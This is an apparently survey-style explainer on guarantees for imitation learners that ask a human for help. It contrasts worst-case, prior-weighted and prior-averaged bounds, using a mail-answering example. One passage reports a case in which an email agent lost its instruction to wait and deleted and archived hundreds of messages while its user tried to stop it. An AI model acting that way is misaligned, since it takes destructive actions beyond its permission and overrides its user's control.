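# Worst-case and prior-based guarantees for imitators that ask a human for help

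## What is an imitator that asks for help?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying the choices of someone who already does the task. It is usually used because people can often show a behaviour far more easily than they can design a reward that would produce it (Foster, Block and Misra, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, 2024). Engineers have used it to steer cars and fly helicopters.

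An imitator is a program that copies the choices of a human, called the demonstrator (some papers write "mentor" or "expert"). Unlike an ordinary imitator, one that asks for help can pass the choice to the demonstrator at any step and see what the demonstrator does, which is called a query. Ideally, the imitator makes queries when it has not yet learned enough to act well, and the queries become rare as it learns.

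One example of an imitator that asks for help is a program that answers a manager's mail, where the manager is the demonstrator. For each message, the program can accept, decline or forward, or it can leave the message for the manager and see how she replies.

### One round

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, write each round as three steps. In the mail example they come to this:

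1. A message $s_t$ arrives. The manager would give it a particular reply, $a_t^m$, which the imitator does not yet see.
2. The imitator reads the message, consults its record of earlier rounds, and either queries ($q_t = 1$) or does not ($q_t = 0$).
3. After a query the imitator sees $a_t^m$ and then acts, normally by sending that reply. Without a query it sees nothing and chooses a reply $a_t$ on its own.

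Papers differ over what happens between the imitator's query and the next message. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), the demonstrator's own action takes effect whenever the imitator queries, so no error can occur on that step. In the standard model of online prediction, the learner receives the answer only after it has committed to a prediction, so a query helps only in later rounds.

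Much of the difficulty is that the program gets no correction when it doesn't ask for help. If it declines an invitation that the manager would have accepted, its record looks the same as if it had been right. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) removes every other signal too, so the learner never observes how good an action was. The goal is to control the probability of an irreparable mistake, and in practice one sees only whether the mistake happened, not how likely it had been.

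The next message may also depend on what the program did with the last one. A curt reply on Monday brings a complaint on Tuesday, and a thread that the program forwards to a colleague may never come back. Theorists often allow for this by imagining an adversary, a rule that picks the next input based on the whole history so far. A bound that holds against every such rule also holds for whatever mail arrives, whether or not the manager's correspondents are trying to defeat the software.

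### Model class, prior, posterior

To decide when to ask, the program needs a way to infer replies it has not seen from those it has. One way is for the designer to specify in advance a set of policies the manager might follow, called the model class. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each reply to each message, given what came before. Before the program sees any mail, the designer also gives each policy $\pi$ in the class a prior weight $w(\pi)$, the probability that $\pi$ is the manager's policy. The weights add up to 1.

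Suppose the class has three members, which differ in how often they decline meetings with outsiders. The program asks the manager about two requests for such meetings, and the manager declines both.

| Model of the manager | Chance of declining | Prior weight | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Even-handed | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
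| Guarded | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The last two columns are posteriors, the weights after updating on what the manager did. To get them, multiply each weight by the probability which that model gave to the observed reply, then rescale so that the weights again add up to 1. In symbols, with $h_{<t}$ for the history before round $t$, Cohen and colleagues write

$$w(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\pi) \prod_{k<t,\; q_k = 1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k}).$$

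The product includes only queried rounds. Replies that the program sends by itself don't change the posterior, because they aren't evidence about the manager.

The update only multiplies weights, so it can never raise a weight of zero. The real manager might accept every morning request and decline every afternoon one, a rule that no model in the table follows. If the requests split evenly between morning and afternoon, the posterior will settle on the even-handed model. That model matches her average acceptance rate but gives even odds on each message, even though the time of day fully determines her answer. More queries increase the posterior weight on this wrong model.

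A setting is realizable if the true demonstrator is in the model class, and otherwise the class is misspecified. Many of the theorems assume realizability, and a designer can make the assumption milder by making the class larger. Cohen and colleagues need only a countable class, which can be as large as the set of all linear-time computer programs, with less prior weight on longer programs. They concede that the assumption is still infeasible in many contexts, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. A demonstrator in the model class can also be a bad one, as Plaut and colleagues note in the 2025 paper, and a faithful imitator of a careless manager will be careless.

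### Errors and queries

An error is a step at which the imitator acts alone and does something different from what the demonstrator would have done. If the manager always gives the same reply to the same message in the same circumstances, one can count errors directly. If her replies are partly random, there is no single right answer, so theorists compare the probabilities of each reply. For example, if she declines a certain kind of request 70% of the time, the program declines it 60% of the time, and both accept it otherwise, their probabilities differ by 0.1 for declining and 0.1 for accepting, a total gap of 0.2 for that step.

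Guarantees usually require the number of queries to the human to be sublinear in the number of rounds, meaning that the share of rounds with a query falls towards zero. If the number of queries grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the imitator asks 100 times in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 times in the first million, so the rate drops from one in a hundred to one in a thousand.

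A bound on errors alone or queries alone is worthless, because a useless program can meet it. A program that queries on every message makes no errors, whatever the manager is like, but it saves her no work. If it never queries, it takes none of her time but may get every message wrong. Cohen and colleagues note that, without a limit on queries, an imitator that always asked would satisfy their theorems about accuracy.

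Between the extremes, reducing one quantity increases the other. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives the intuitive reason. A learner abstains (answers "I don't know", which for an imitator means querying the human) when it is unsure, and it would often get those cases wrong if it had to answer. An imitator that asks less therefore has to guess on the hard messages.

*The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) reports how allowing mistakes reduces the number of abstentions needed in classification with a finite class of $N$ candidate rules. An algorithm that never errs needs $N - 1$ abstentions, but one that may make up to $k$ mistakes needs only $(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$. For a class of a million possible managers, that is 999,999 queries with no mistakes, 2,000 with one mistake allowed, 300 with two and 60 with five. Whether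 fewer queries justify a mistake depends on how serious it is, since misfiling a newsletter does less harm than insulting the firm's largest client. Plaut and colleagues similarly keep errors and queries as separate objectives in the 2025 paper, because it is unclear how to weight them in a single score.

In a simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and picks restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom quits if it becomes clear that someone is choosing with the wrong probabilities. The class contains about half a million models of her. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made about 487 queries per run on average, and no client quit. That is about one query per 67 steps, but only about three steps in eight called for a recommendation, so the rate is closer to one query per 25 real decisions. This is still a large reduction from asking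 every time. The simulated demonstrator had exactly the same form as the models in the class, so the experiment was realizable by construction and doesn't show what happens when the human is of some other kind.

Commercial products also ask questions, but without proven guarantees. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic adds that some of the questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. This would be hard to settle from usage logs, since they don't record what the user would have chosen when the agent went ahead without asking. The same data also show the burden of asking. Humans had some involvement in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One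 likely reason, according to Anthropic, is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Why not train first and deploy afterwards?

A simpler plan would confine the manager's help to a training period. She answers her own mail for three months, the program learns from the record, and from then on it works alone. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. Its weakness is that the record contains only situations that resulted from the manager's own replies. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how a small deviation takes the learner into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where the learner is less accurate, so further deviations accumulate. *DART* (2017) recalls an early self-driving car that had learned from human driving but steered towards the edge of the road and could not recover.

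Ross and Bagnell quantified this in 2010, in a bound that Foster and colleagues restate. If the imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations that the demonstrator's own behaviour produces, the chance of at least one error in a task of $H$ steps is at most about $H\varepsilon$. After an error, all the remaining steps, up to $H$ of them, may go wrong, so the expected number of bad steps can be of order $H^2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, that is ten bad steps, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step.

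One standard remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), already uses queries. It runs the trained policy, asks the expert for the correct action in the states the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method. A drawback, according to *DART*, is that the robot has to visit potentially dangerous states to collect these corrections.

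Foster and colleagues have since weakened the case against training once. They show that changing behaviour cloning's training objective to the logarithmic loss reduces the damage to linear growth in $H$ when the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, and that querying the expert during training cannot improve on this without further assumptions. Learning from a fixed record therefore does not always lead to compounding errors. Their main analysis assumes that the expert is in the class, though they extend the main results to misspecified classes. All their results concern tasks that end and start afresh.

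Email correspondence can't be reset and begun again. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate what all the clients will want. If the program receives a kind of message that wasn't in the three months of messages, it has to guess or ask for help.

When some mistakes are permanent, a learner can't rely on guessing to learn. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this in the 2025 paper with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it doesn't know which is which. If it tries one to find out, it learns the answer too late to change the outcome. A demonstrator who knows the answer can give it before the learner acts, which is the main argument for letting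 the learner keep asking for help after deployment.

Permanence also affects how one should count errors. Many bounds compare the learner with the demonstrator on the inputs the learner itself encountered. Suppose the program offends a client, the client leaves, and the program then handles the remaining mail exactly as the manager would. Counted this way, the program has made one error in thousands of messages, even though the manager would have kept the client.

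Few actions by present-day agents appear irreversible. Anthropic puts the share at 0.8%, based on its own model's classification. Its example is sending an email to a customer, which the mail program does routinely.

A trial period may reveal little about how an agent will behave in real use, as shown by a case that Mint's *Could your AI agent blackmail you* (2026) dates to February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw go through her inbox. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, according to posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its working record, and it lost the instruction to wait. It then trashed and archived hundreds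 of messages while she typed at it to stop. This is one user's account, and OpenClaw was following an instruction to ask, with no learned estimate of its own uncertainty. The theorems also don't cover this failure, because they assume that the querying mechanism runs as specified.

They also make an assumption about the manager. The designer chooses a class of possible managers and a prior over it, perhaps before meeting her. Her upbringing, earlier jobs and clients formed her habits independently of the class and the prior. Some guarantees hold for every demonstrator in the class whatever the prior, some hold for each demonstrator but weaken as her prior weight falls, and some hold only on average over demonstrators drawn from the prior. What does each kind guarantee for a manager whom the designer thought improbable or left out of the class?

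## What exactly does each kind of guarantee promise?

Let $L(\pi,\mu)$ be a measure of the imitator's errors or queries, such as the expected number of either, when the demonstrator follows policy $\pi$ and the environment $\mu$ produces each input. The environment may be an adversary.

A worst-case guarantee gives one number $B$ for everybody in the model class $\Pi$:

$$\exists B \;\; \forall \mu \;\; \forall \pi \in \Pi: \quad L(\pi,\mu) \le B$$

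The designer can announce $B$ before meeting the manager, and $B$ is the same for every manager in the class.

A prior-weighted guarantee also holds for every member of the class, but the number depends on which member she is:

$$\forall \mu \;\; \forall \pi \in \Pi: \quad L(\pi,\mu) \le f\big(1/w(\pi)\big)$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function, so the bound weakens as the designer's prior weight on her falls.

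A prior-averaged guarantee limits only a weighted sum:

$$\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} w(\pi)\, L(\pi,\mu) \le \varepsilon$$

A manager with a tiny weight adds almost nothing to this sum, even if the imitator gets all her mail wrong. Some guarantees of this kind hold for every environment, and others hold only for inputs that arrive at random.

### What stays random

KWIK, short for "knows what it knows", is a framework for worst-case guarantees. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) lets an adversary choose both the rule to be learned and every input. Every prediction the learner makes must be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and a single miss fails the whole run. A run may fail with probability at most $\delta$, and the number of abstentions must stay below a bound fixed in advance.

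The $\delta$ allows for bad luck with one particular manager. If she declines a certain kind of request 70% of the time, the learner sees her individual answers but not that rate, and an unlucky streak can mislead it. If her answers are fixed and the learner makes no random choices, $\delta$ can be zero because nothing in the run is random.

A prior-weighted guarantee also concerns one fixed manager. Its average is over repeated runs of the same year with that manager. The mail, her partly random replies and the imitator's random choices vary between runs.

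For a prior-averaged guarantee, each run begins by drawing a new manager from the prior. The classic example is query by committee, an algorithm that picks two rules at random from those that fit the answers so far and asks when they disagree. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, prove that it succeeds with probability above $1-\delta$ over the choice of the target rule, the inputs and the algorithm's own choices. The failures that $\delta$ allows can include every run with a particular manager, as well as runs with unlucky draws. If the designer gave a manager a weight below $\delta$, the theorem can be true even though the algorithm fails with her every time.

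### Why the Bayesian imitator's bounds are not averages over the prior

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues starts from a prior and updates it, so it is easy to assume that its guarantees are averages over that prior. Their bound on queries shows otherwise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi^i_\alpha}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_q(h_{<t})^3\right] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(24\,w(\pi^d)^{-1}+12\right)$$

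In this formula, $\theta_q$ is the probability that the imitator queries at a given step, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\pi^d$ is the true demonstrator. The designer sets the threshold $\alpha$, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the imitator consider more models before it acts alone. Because $\theta_q$ is cubed, a step where the imitator is certain to query adds 1 to the sum, while a step with a 10% chance of a query adds only 0.001. The bound therefore allows the imitator to keep querying forever at a declining rate.

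The expectation on the left is over runs in which the environment $\mu$ supplies the observations, the imitator $\pi^i_\alpha$ picks the actions, and the true demonstrator answers its queries. The left side contains no sum over $\Pi$, and the prior appears only on the right, as the number $w(\pi^d)$.

Averaging this bound over the prior doesn't always give a useful result either. The average is the sum of $w(\pi) \cdot 24/w(\pi)$ over the class, so each member contributes exactly 24, and the total is infinite for an infinite class such as the set of all linear-time programs.

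The other four theorems also hold for each fixed demonstrator in the class. The environment can respond to the whole history by any rule, even an adversarial one, though two of the theorems require it to respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The bound above therefore covers the same range of inputs as KWIK. But KWIK has one bound for all humans in the class, while the Bayesian imitator's bound is weaker for humans the designer thought unlikely.

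A Bayesian method can also have a worst-case guarantee. In a finite class of $K$ models with equal weights, every $w$ is $1/K$, so a prior-weighted bound is the same for every model. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, build a KWIK learner this way. It predicts with the posterior-weighted mixture of the models and abstains when it can't rule out a large error. With high probability, it abstains at most on the order of $(K/\varepsilon)\ln(K/\delta)$ times, whichever model is true. This learner has an advantage over an imitator because it sees the outcome of every step, not just those on which it abstains. The method doesn't carry over to an infinite class, where the weights can't all be equal and some must be arbitrarily small.

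The table below compares these frameworks with selective sampling. In the online form that Li and colleagues describe, a selective sampler asks for labels at random, with a probability that changes as it learns. Query by committee also chooses which labels to ask for, but its analysis relies on a prior.

| | Inputs | Demonstrator | Source of randomness | Errors allowed | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
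| KWIK | Any, chosen by an adversary | Any in the class | Noise in the answers, learner's own choices | None, except in failed runs (probability at most $\delta$) | Abstentions |
| Selective sampling, online | Any sequence | No prior | Learner's choice of when to ask | Some | Expected mistakes and expected label requests |
| Bayesian imitator | Any environment | Any in the class, at a cost that grows with $1/w$ | Demonstrator's choices, environment, imitator's choices | Shrinking gaps from the demonstrator's probabilities, except with probability at most $\alpha/w$ | Cubed query probabilities and cubed gaps, summed over the run |
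| Query by committee | Independent draws from one distribution | Drawn from the prior | Demonstrator, inputs, learner's choices | An error rate below $\varepsilon$ after training | Labels requested, inputs examined |

### A thousand requests

Suppose 1,000 different requests each reach the manager's inbox once, and the program may grant a request only if she would consider it safe. The model class has 1,001 rules. One rule makes every request safe, and the designer gives it a prior weight of 0.99. Each of the other 1,000 rules makes exactly one request unsafe, a different one for each rule. These rules have a weight of 0.00001 each, or 0.01 in total.

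Li and colleagues' enumeration algorithm is a cautious learner that acts only when all the surviving rules agree. Request 1 is unsafe under one rare rule and safe under the other thousand rules, so the learner asks. If the manager answers "safe", the learner eliminates that rare rule. Request 2 is unsafe under a different rare rule, so the learner asks again, and it continues this way as long as she answers "safe". With a manager who considers everything safe, the learner asks 1,000 times and saves her no work. With a manager who objects only to request 700, it asks 700 times, and her 700th answer eliminates every rule but hers. It never errs with any of the 1,001 possible managers, whatever order the requests arrive in.

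A relaxed learner accepts a 1% risk of error over the whole run, averaged over the prior. The chance that request 1 is unsafe is 0.00001, so it grants the request without asking. Because it gets no answer, its posterior doesn't change, and it treats request 2 the same way. By the end it has granted all 1,000 requests without asking. The average probability of an error is 1,000 × 0.00001, or exactly 1%, so it meets its target. The guarantee therefore holds even though the learner is certain to err with 1,000 of the 1,001 possible managers, the ones who follow a rare rule.

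The 1% figure also holds for every order of the requests, even one an adversary picks. A prior-averaged guarantee can therefore hold for worst-case inputs without guaranteeing anything for a particular human.

The imitator of Cohen and colleagues can behave like either learner, depending on $\alpha$. Roughly, it ignores models whose posterior weight is below a fraction $\alpha$ of the total. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, it ignores all the rare rules and never asks. With $\alpha = 0.000001$, it considers every rule and asks as often as the cautious learner. One of the theorems shows that the true demonstrator always stays among the models under consideration with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. For a manager with a rare rule, this bound is 0.9 with the smaller $\alpha$ and $-9$ with the larger. A negative bound guarantees nothing, and the imitator does err in that case.

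The bound on queries is too loose to help at this scale. With the smaller $\alpha$ and a manager who considers everything safe, it is about $7 \times 10^{19}$ queries, while the run has only 1,000 requests.

Examples like this recur in the literature as the hard case. Cohen and colleagues describe a class in which many models of similar weight almost agree with the truth, but a different one disagrees at each step, so the posterior weight of the truth rises very slowly. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* considers rules that each mark one of $2^n$ inputs as positive. For $n = 10$, a learner that may never err can need 1,023 abstentions, while one that guesses "negative" until it finds out it is wrong makes at most one mistake. The relaxed learner above never finds out it is wrong, and errs only once because each request arrives only once. If the unsafe request came back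 every week, the learner would grant it every week.

The number of queries needed depends less on the size of the class than on how its rules disagree. If each of the manager's answers eliminated half of the remaining rules, ten queries would be enough to identify one rule among 1,001.

### Converting one kind of guarantee into another

A prior-averaged guarantee does imply a bound for each person. No term in the weighted sum is negative, so none can exceed the total, and therefore $L(\pi,\mu) \le \varepsilon / w(\pi)$. For a manager with a rare rule, the bound is $0.01 / 0.00001 = 1{,}000$ errors in 1,000 requests.

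The opposite conversion can work well but discards information. Lattimore and colleagues restate a classic result about a Bayesian learner that sees every outcome. For each fixed true model with prior probability $w$, the expected total error of the learner's predictions is at most $\ln(1/w)$. Error here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the example, the bound is 0.01 for the manager who considers everything safe and 11.5 for one with a rare rule. Averaging the bound over the prior gives the prior's entropy, here about 0.125.

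A designer who knew only that average could recover a bound for the rare manager by dividing the average by her weight, as Lattimore and colleagues do in one of their proofs for a related quantity. That bound would be about 12,500, whereas the bound before averaging was 11.5. So if a proof provides a guarantee for each human, it is better to state that guarantee, even if the average looks more impressive.

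### Three ways in which the human may not fit the prior

A critic might object that the real manager was not drawn from the prior. This could mean that she is in the class but improbable under the prior, outside the class but close to a member, or outside it and far from every member. The example of the thousand requests arriving in numerical order shows how much it matters which of these is true.

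| Requests the manager considers unsafe | Her place in the class | Cautious learner | Relaxed learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Member, weight 0.99 | 1,000 queries, no errors | No queries, no errors |
| Request 700 | Member, weight 0.00001 | 700 queries, no errors | No queries, 1 error |
| Requests 200 and 700 | Outside, one request away from a member | 200 queries, 1 error | No queries, 2 errors |
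| Every even-numbered request | Outside, far from all members | 2 queries, 499 errors | No queries, 500 errors |

When the manager is in the class but has low prior weight, worst-case guarantees still hold in full. Prior-weighted guarantees also hold, but with looser bounds, provided that the designer has set $\alpha$ below her weight. Only prior-averaged guarantees can fail completely.

The manager who objects to requests 200 and 700 is just outside the class. The cautious learner asks about each request up to the 200th, which she says is unsafe. Only one rule in the class fits her answers, and under it every other request is safe, so the learner grants request 700 without asking. She differs from that rule on only one request in a thousand, but granting that request might lose the firm its largest client, so closeness on average can be the wrong measure.

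Cohen and colleagues do not cover the nearly realizable case. They suggest only that it is plausible that if the closest model in the class makes certain bad events unlikely, the imitator will too. Here the closest model would grant request 700, so the conjecture would not protect her even if it were true.

When the manager objects to every even-numbered request, the cautious learner asks twice and then makes 499 errors without asking again. Li and colleagues require a KWIK learner's limit on abstentions to hold even when the truth is outside its hypothesis class, but they note that its predictions need not be accurate in that case. A designer who watched only the query rate would wrongly conclude that the learner had picked up the manager's habits unusually fast.

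*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops the assumption that the truth is in the class and instead bounds regret, which is the learner's loss minus that of the best rule in the class. For this manager, that rule also makes 499 errors. If queries add nothing to the loss, the cautious learner has zero regret, but the manager still has 499 wrongly granted requests.

The designer can bring more people into the class by adding rules. There are 499,500 ways to make exactly two requests unsafe. If the class includes all of them, the cautious learner makes no errors with the manager who objects to requests 200 and 700, and it stops asking her after 700 queries. However, each added rule needs some prior weight. If the designer sets aside 0.001 for all the pairs, each gets about two billionths, so this manager is in the class but extremely improbable. The designer could also include all $2^{1000}$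 ways of sorting the requests into safe and unsafe. Every manager would then be in the class, but a manager's past answers would rule out no possibility for the next request, so the cautious learner would ask every manager all 1,000 times.

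## What do guarantees against every input sequence cost?

In the thousand-request example, the cautious learner never errs with any manager in the class, but it may have to ask about every request. KWIK, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2008 and described in a longer version in 2011, formalizes this caution. Except in failed runs, which have probability at most $\delta$, every prediction must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value $h^*(x)$, where $h^*$ is a function in the model class $H$. In the mail example, $h^*(x)$ could be the probability that the manager declines message $x$.

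The learner gets feedback only when it abstains, and then sees either $h^*(x)$ or a noisy observation of it, such as a single decision to accept or decline. The number of abstentions must stay within a bound $B(\varepsilon,\delta)$, which is ideally polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the parameters that describe $H$. Since $B$ doesn't depend on the number of rounds, a KWIK learner eventually stops asking. A sublinear number of queries is a weaker requirement, because it lets the imitator keep asking forever at a falling rate.

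The framework is meant for learners whose actions affect what they see next, and older frameworks fit that case badly. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning assumes that all inputs come from one fixed distribution, which rules out mail that changes in response to the program's replies. The mistake-bound model lets an adversary choose the inputs, but the learner has to predict every time, and its last mistake may come at any point.

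Li and colleagues use a small route-finding problem to show what can go wrong when a learner guesses. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of three features, and the agent doesn't know the weights. It drives the middle route, which costs 13, and finds weights that fit everything it has seen. Those weights put the top route at 14, so the agent takes the middle route forever, although the top route really costs 12. A KWIK learner instead checks whether the costs it has seen determine the cost of a new road. If they do, it calculates the cost exactly without driving the road. Otherwise, it treats the cost as unknown and tries the road. With $d$ features, this happens at most $d$ times, because each unknown road adds an independent equation for the $d$ weights.

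### A finite class without noise

Suppose $H$ is finite and the manager always gives the same answer to the same message. The cautious learner, Li and colleagues' enumeration algorithm, keeps a list of the rules that fit every answer so far and predicts only when all the rules on the list agree.

The true rule fits every answer, so the algorithm never deletes it. When all the remaining rules agree, the true rule is among them, so the prediction is correct. When the algorithm abstains, at least two remaining rules disagree, so the answer rules out at least one of them. The list starts with $|H|$ rules and always keeps the true one, so the algorithm abstains at most $|H|-1$ times. This proof uses neither a prior nor any assumption about the order of the inputs.

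The more the designer can rule out in advance, the better this bound is. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar has $n$ regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With 20 regulars there are about a million possible groups, so a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might abstain a million times. But there are only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration abstains at most 379 times.

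### Noisy answers

If the manager's answers are partly random, one answer no longer rules out a model. The simplest case is a single kind of request that she declines with an unknown probability $p$. The learner abstains on the first $T$ requests and from then on predicts $\hat p$, the share she declined. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, $\hat p$ is off by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

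$$B(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The learner needs 185 queries to estimate $p$ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and 18,445 to estimate it to within 0.01. If the manager could tell the learner the value of $p$, one query would be enough.

For linear problems like the route-finding example, noise also raises the bound that Li and colleagues report from $d$ abstentions to the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, leaving out logarithmic factors. With ten features and an accuracy of 0.1, the bound rises from 10 abstentions to around ten million.

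### The price of never erring

Suppose the manager approves invoices up to a fixed limit, which could be any whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,000,000. If the program could choose which amounts to ask about, it could find her limit in 20 questions by halving the range each time. But it has to deal with invoices in the order suppliers send them. If they arrive as £2, £3, £4 and so on, each approval rules out only one possible limit, and a program that never errs may have to ask 999,999 times.

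A learner that is allowed to err can predict by majority vote of the remaining rules. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of those rules were wrong too and are removed, so it makes at most $\log_2 |H|$ mistakes, or 19 for a million rules, and it never abstains.

For some classes the gap is even larger. In the earlier example, where each rule marks one of $2^n$ inputs as positive, a KWIK learner may need $2^n-1$ abstentions, while a learner that guesses makes at most one mistake. Li and colleagues also consider rules that mark an input as positive only if it meets every condition in an unknown set. With $n$ possible conditions, a learner that guesses makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ abstentions. For 100 conditions, that is at most 101 mistakes compared with about $10^{15}$ abstentions.

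### Buying fewer queries with a few mistakes

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, look for algorithms between these extremes. Their method for one permitted mistake, applied to the million spending limits, has the learner count how many of the remaining rules disagree with the majority on each invoice. If fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}=1{,}000$ disagree, the learner goes with the majority. Otherwise it abstains.

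Each abstention before the first mistake removes at least 1,000 rules, so there can be at most 1,000 such abstentions. If the learner makes its one mistake, the correct rule was in the minority, so fewer than 1,000 rules remain. The learner then switches to enumeration, which abstains fewer than 1,000 more times. In total, it abstains at most $2\sqrt{|H|}=2{,}000$ times.

Repeating the argument for $k$ mistakes gives the formula quoted earlier, $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$. The problem resembles the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only $k+1$ eggs to break. Sayedi and colleagues use the puzzle's known solution to lower the bound for one mistake to about $\sqrt{2|H|}$, or 1,414.

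These bounds depend only on the number of rules. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* gives the exact price for each class. The extended Littlestone dimension, $\mathrm{ELdim}(H,k)$, is the largest number of rounds with a mistake or an abstention that an adversary can force on every deterministic learner that makes at most $k$ mistakes. For a finite class with more than one rule and $k\ge 1$, one can compute it recursively:

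$$\mathrm{ELdim}(H,k) = 1+\max_{x,\,y}\ \min\big(\mathrm{ELdim}(H_{x,y},\,k-1),\ \mathrm{ELdim}(H_{x,-y},\,k)\big)$$

Here $H_{x,y}$ is the set of rules that give input $x$ the label $y$, and $x$ ranges over inputs on which the rules disagree. The adversary picks the input and the labels it will reveal. The learner can predict a label, which leaves it with $k-1$ allowed mistakes if the prediction is wrong, or abstain and keep all $k$. The optimal learner computes the worst-case total for each option and takes the option with the lowest. No deterministic learner can guarantee a lower total.

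For a finite set $H$ of thresholds, such as the spending limits, the dimension is the largest $t$ for which $\binom{t}{0}+\binom{t}{1}+\dots+\binom{t}{k+1}\le |H|$. The table compares this with Sayedi and colleagues' formula for a million limits.

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions, by the formula | Mistakes and abstentions together, for the optimal learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
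| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 19 | 39 | 19 |

Most of the saving comes from the first mistake or two, but the adversary decides which invoices the learner gets wrong.

In other classes, the learner can't gradually trade mistakes for questions. Suppose the manager approves all but at most $l$ requests, out of infinitely many. A learner that may make $l$ mistakes never has to ask, because it can approve each request until she corrects it, even if it gets every objection wrong. If it may make only $l-1$ mistakes, the extended Littlestone dimension is infinite, and an adversary can make it ask without limit.

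### Mistakes that nobody corrects

Both the formula of Sayedi and colleagues and the extended Littlestone dimension assume that the learner sees the right answer after every round, even when it didn't ask. An imitator usually sees it only when it asks, and without feedback on the other rounds, most of the saving can disappear.

In the earlier example of the thousand requests, the manager objects to at most one. With full feedback, a learner that is allowed one mistake never needs to ask for help, because it can grant every request until she objects, and then it knows her rule exactly.

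Now suppose that the learner sees an answer only when it asks, that each request arrives six times, and that a deterministic learner may make at most five mistakes. If it grants some request all six times without asking, it makes six mistakes with the manager who objects to that request, so it must ask about or refuse each request at least once. With the manager who considers everything safe, each refusal without asking is a mistake, so the learner can avoid asking about at most five requests by refusing them. It must ask about the other 995, which is five fewer queries than if it were allowed no mistakes.

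### Weakening the adversary

If the manager's spending limit can be any real number, the extended Littlestone dimension is infinite no matter how many mistakes the learner is allowed. Recent work tries to avoid such results by limiting what the adversary controls. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026), an adversary corrupts some inputs, and the rest come from a fixed distribution the learner doesn't know. The learner is not penalized for abstaining on a corrupted input.

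The paper introduces a family of algorithms called AbstainBoost. Against an adversary that chooses its inputs in advance, they make on the order of $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes and $d^2T^{1-\alpha}$ unnecessary abstentions in $T$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, where the designer picks $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For spending limits it is 1, even if there are infinitely many possible limits.

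With $\alpha = 1/4$ and $d=1$, both quantities grow as $T^{3/4}$, which is about 32,000 in a million rounds, ignoring constants. The paper also proves that no algorithm can keep both below the order of $\sqrt T$, or 1,000 in a million rounds. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies the same trade-off.

### Selective sampling with a linear model

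In selective sampling, the learner predicts in every round and sees the label only if it asks, so it gets as little feedback as an imitator does. It can still have useful guarantees if the designer assumes more about how the labels are generated.

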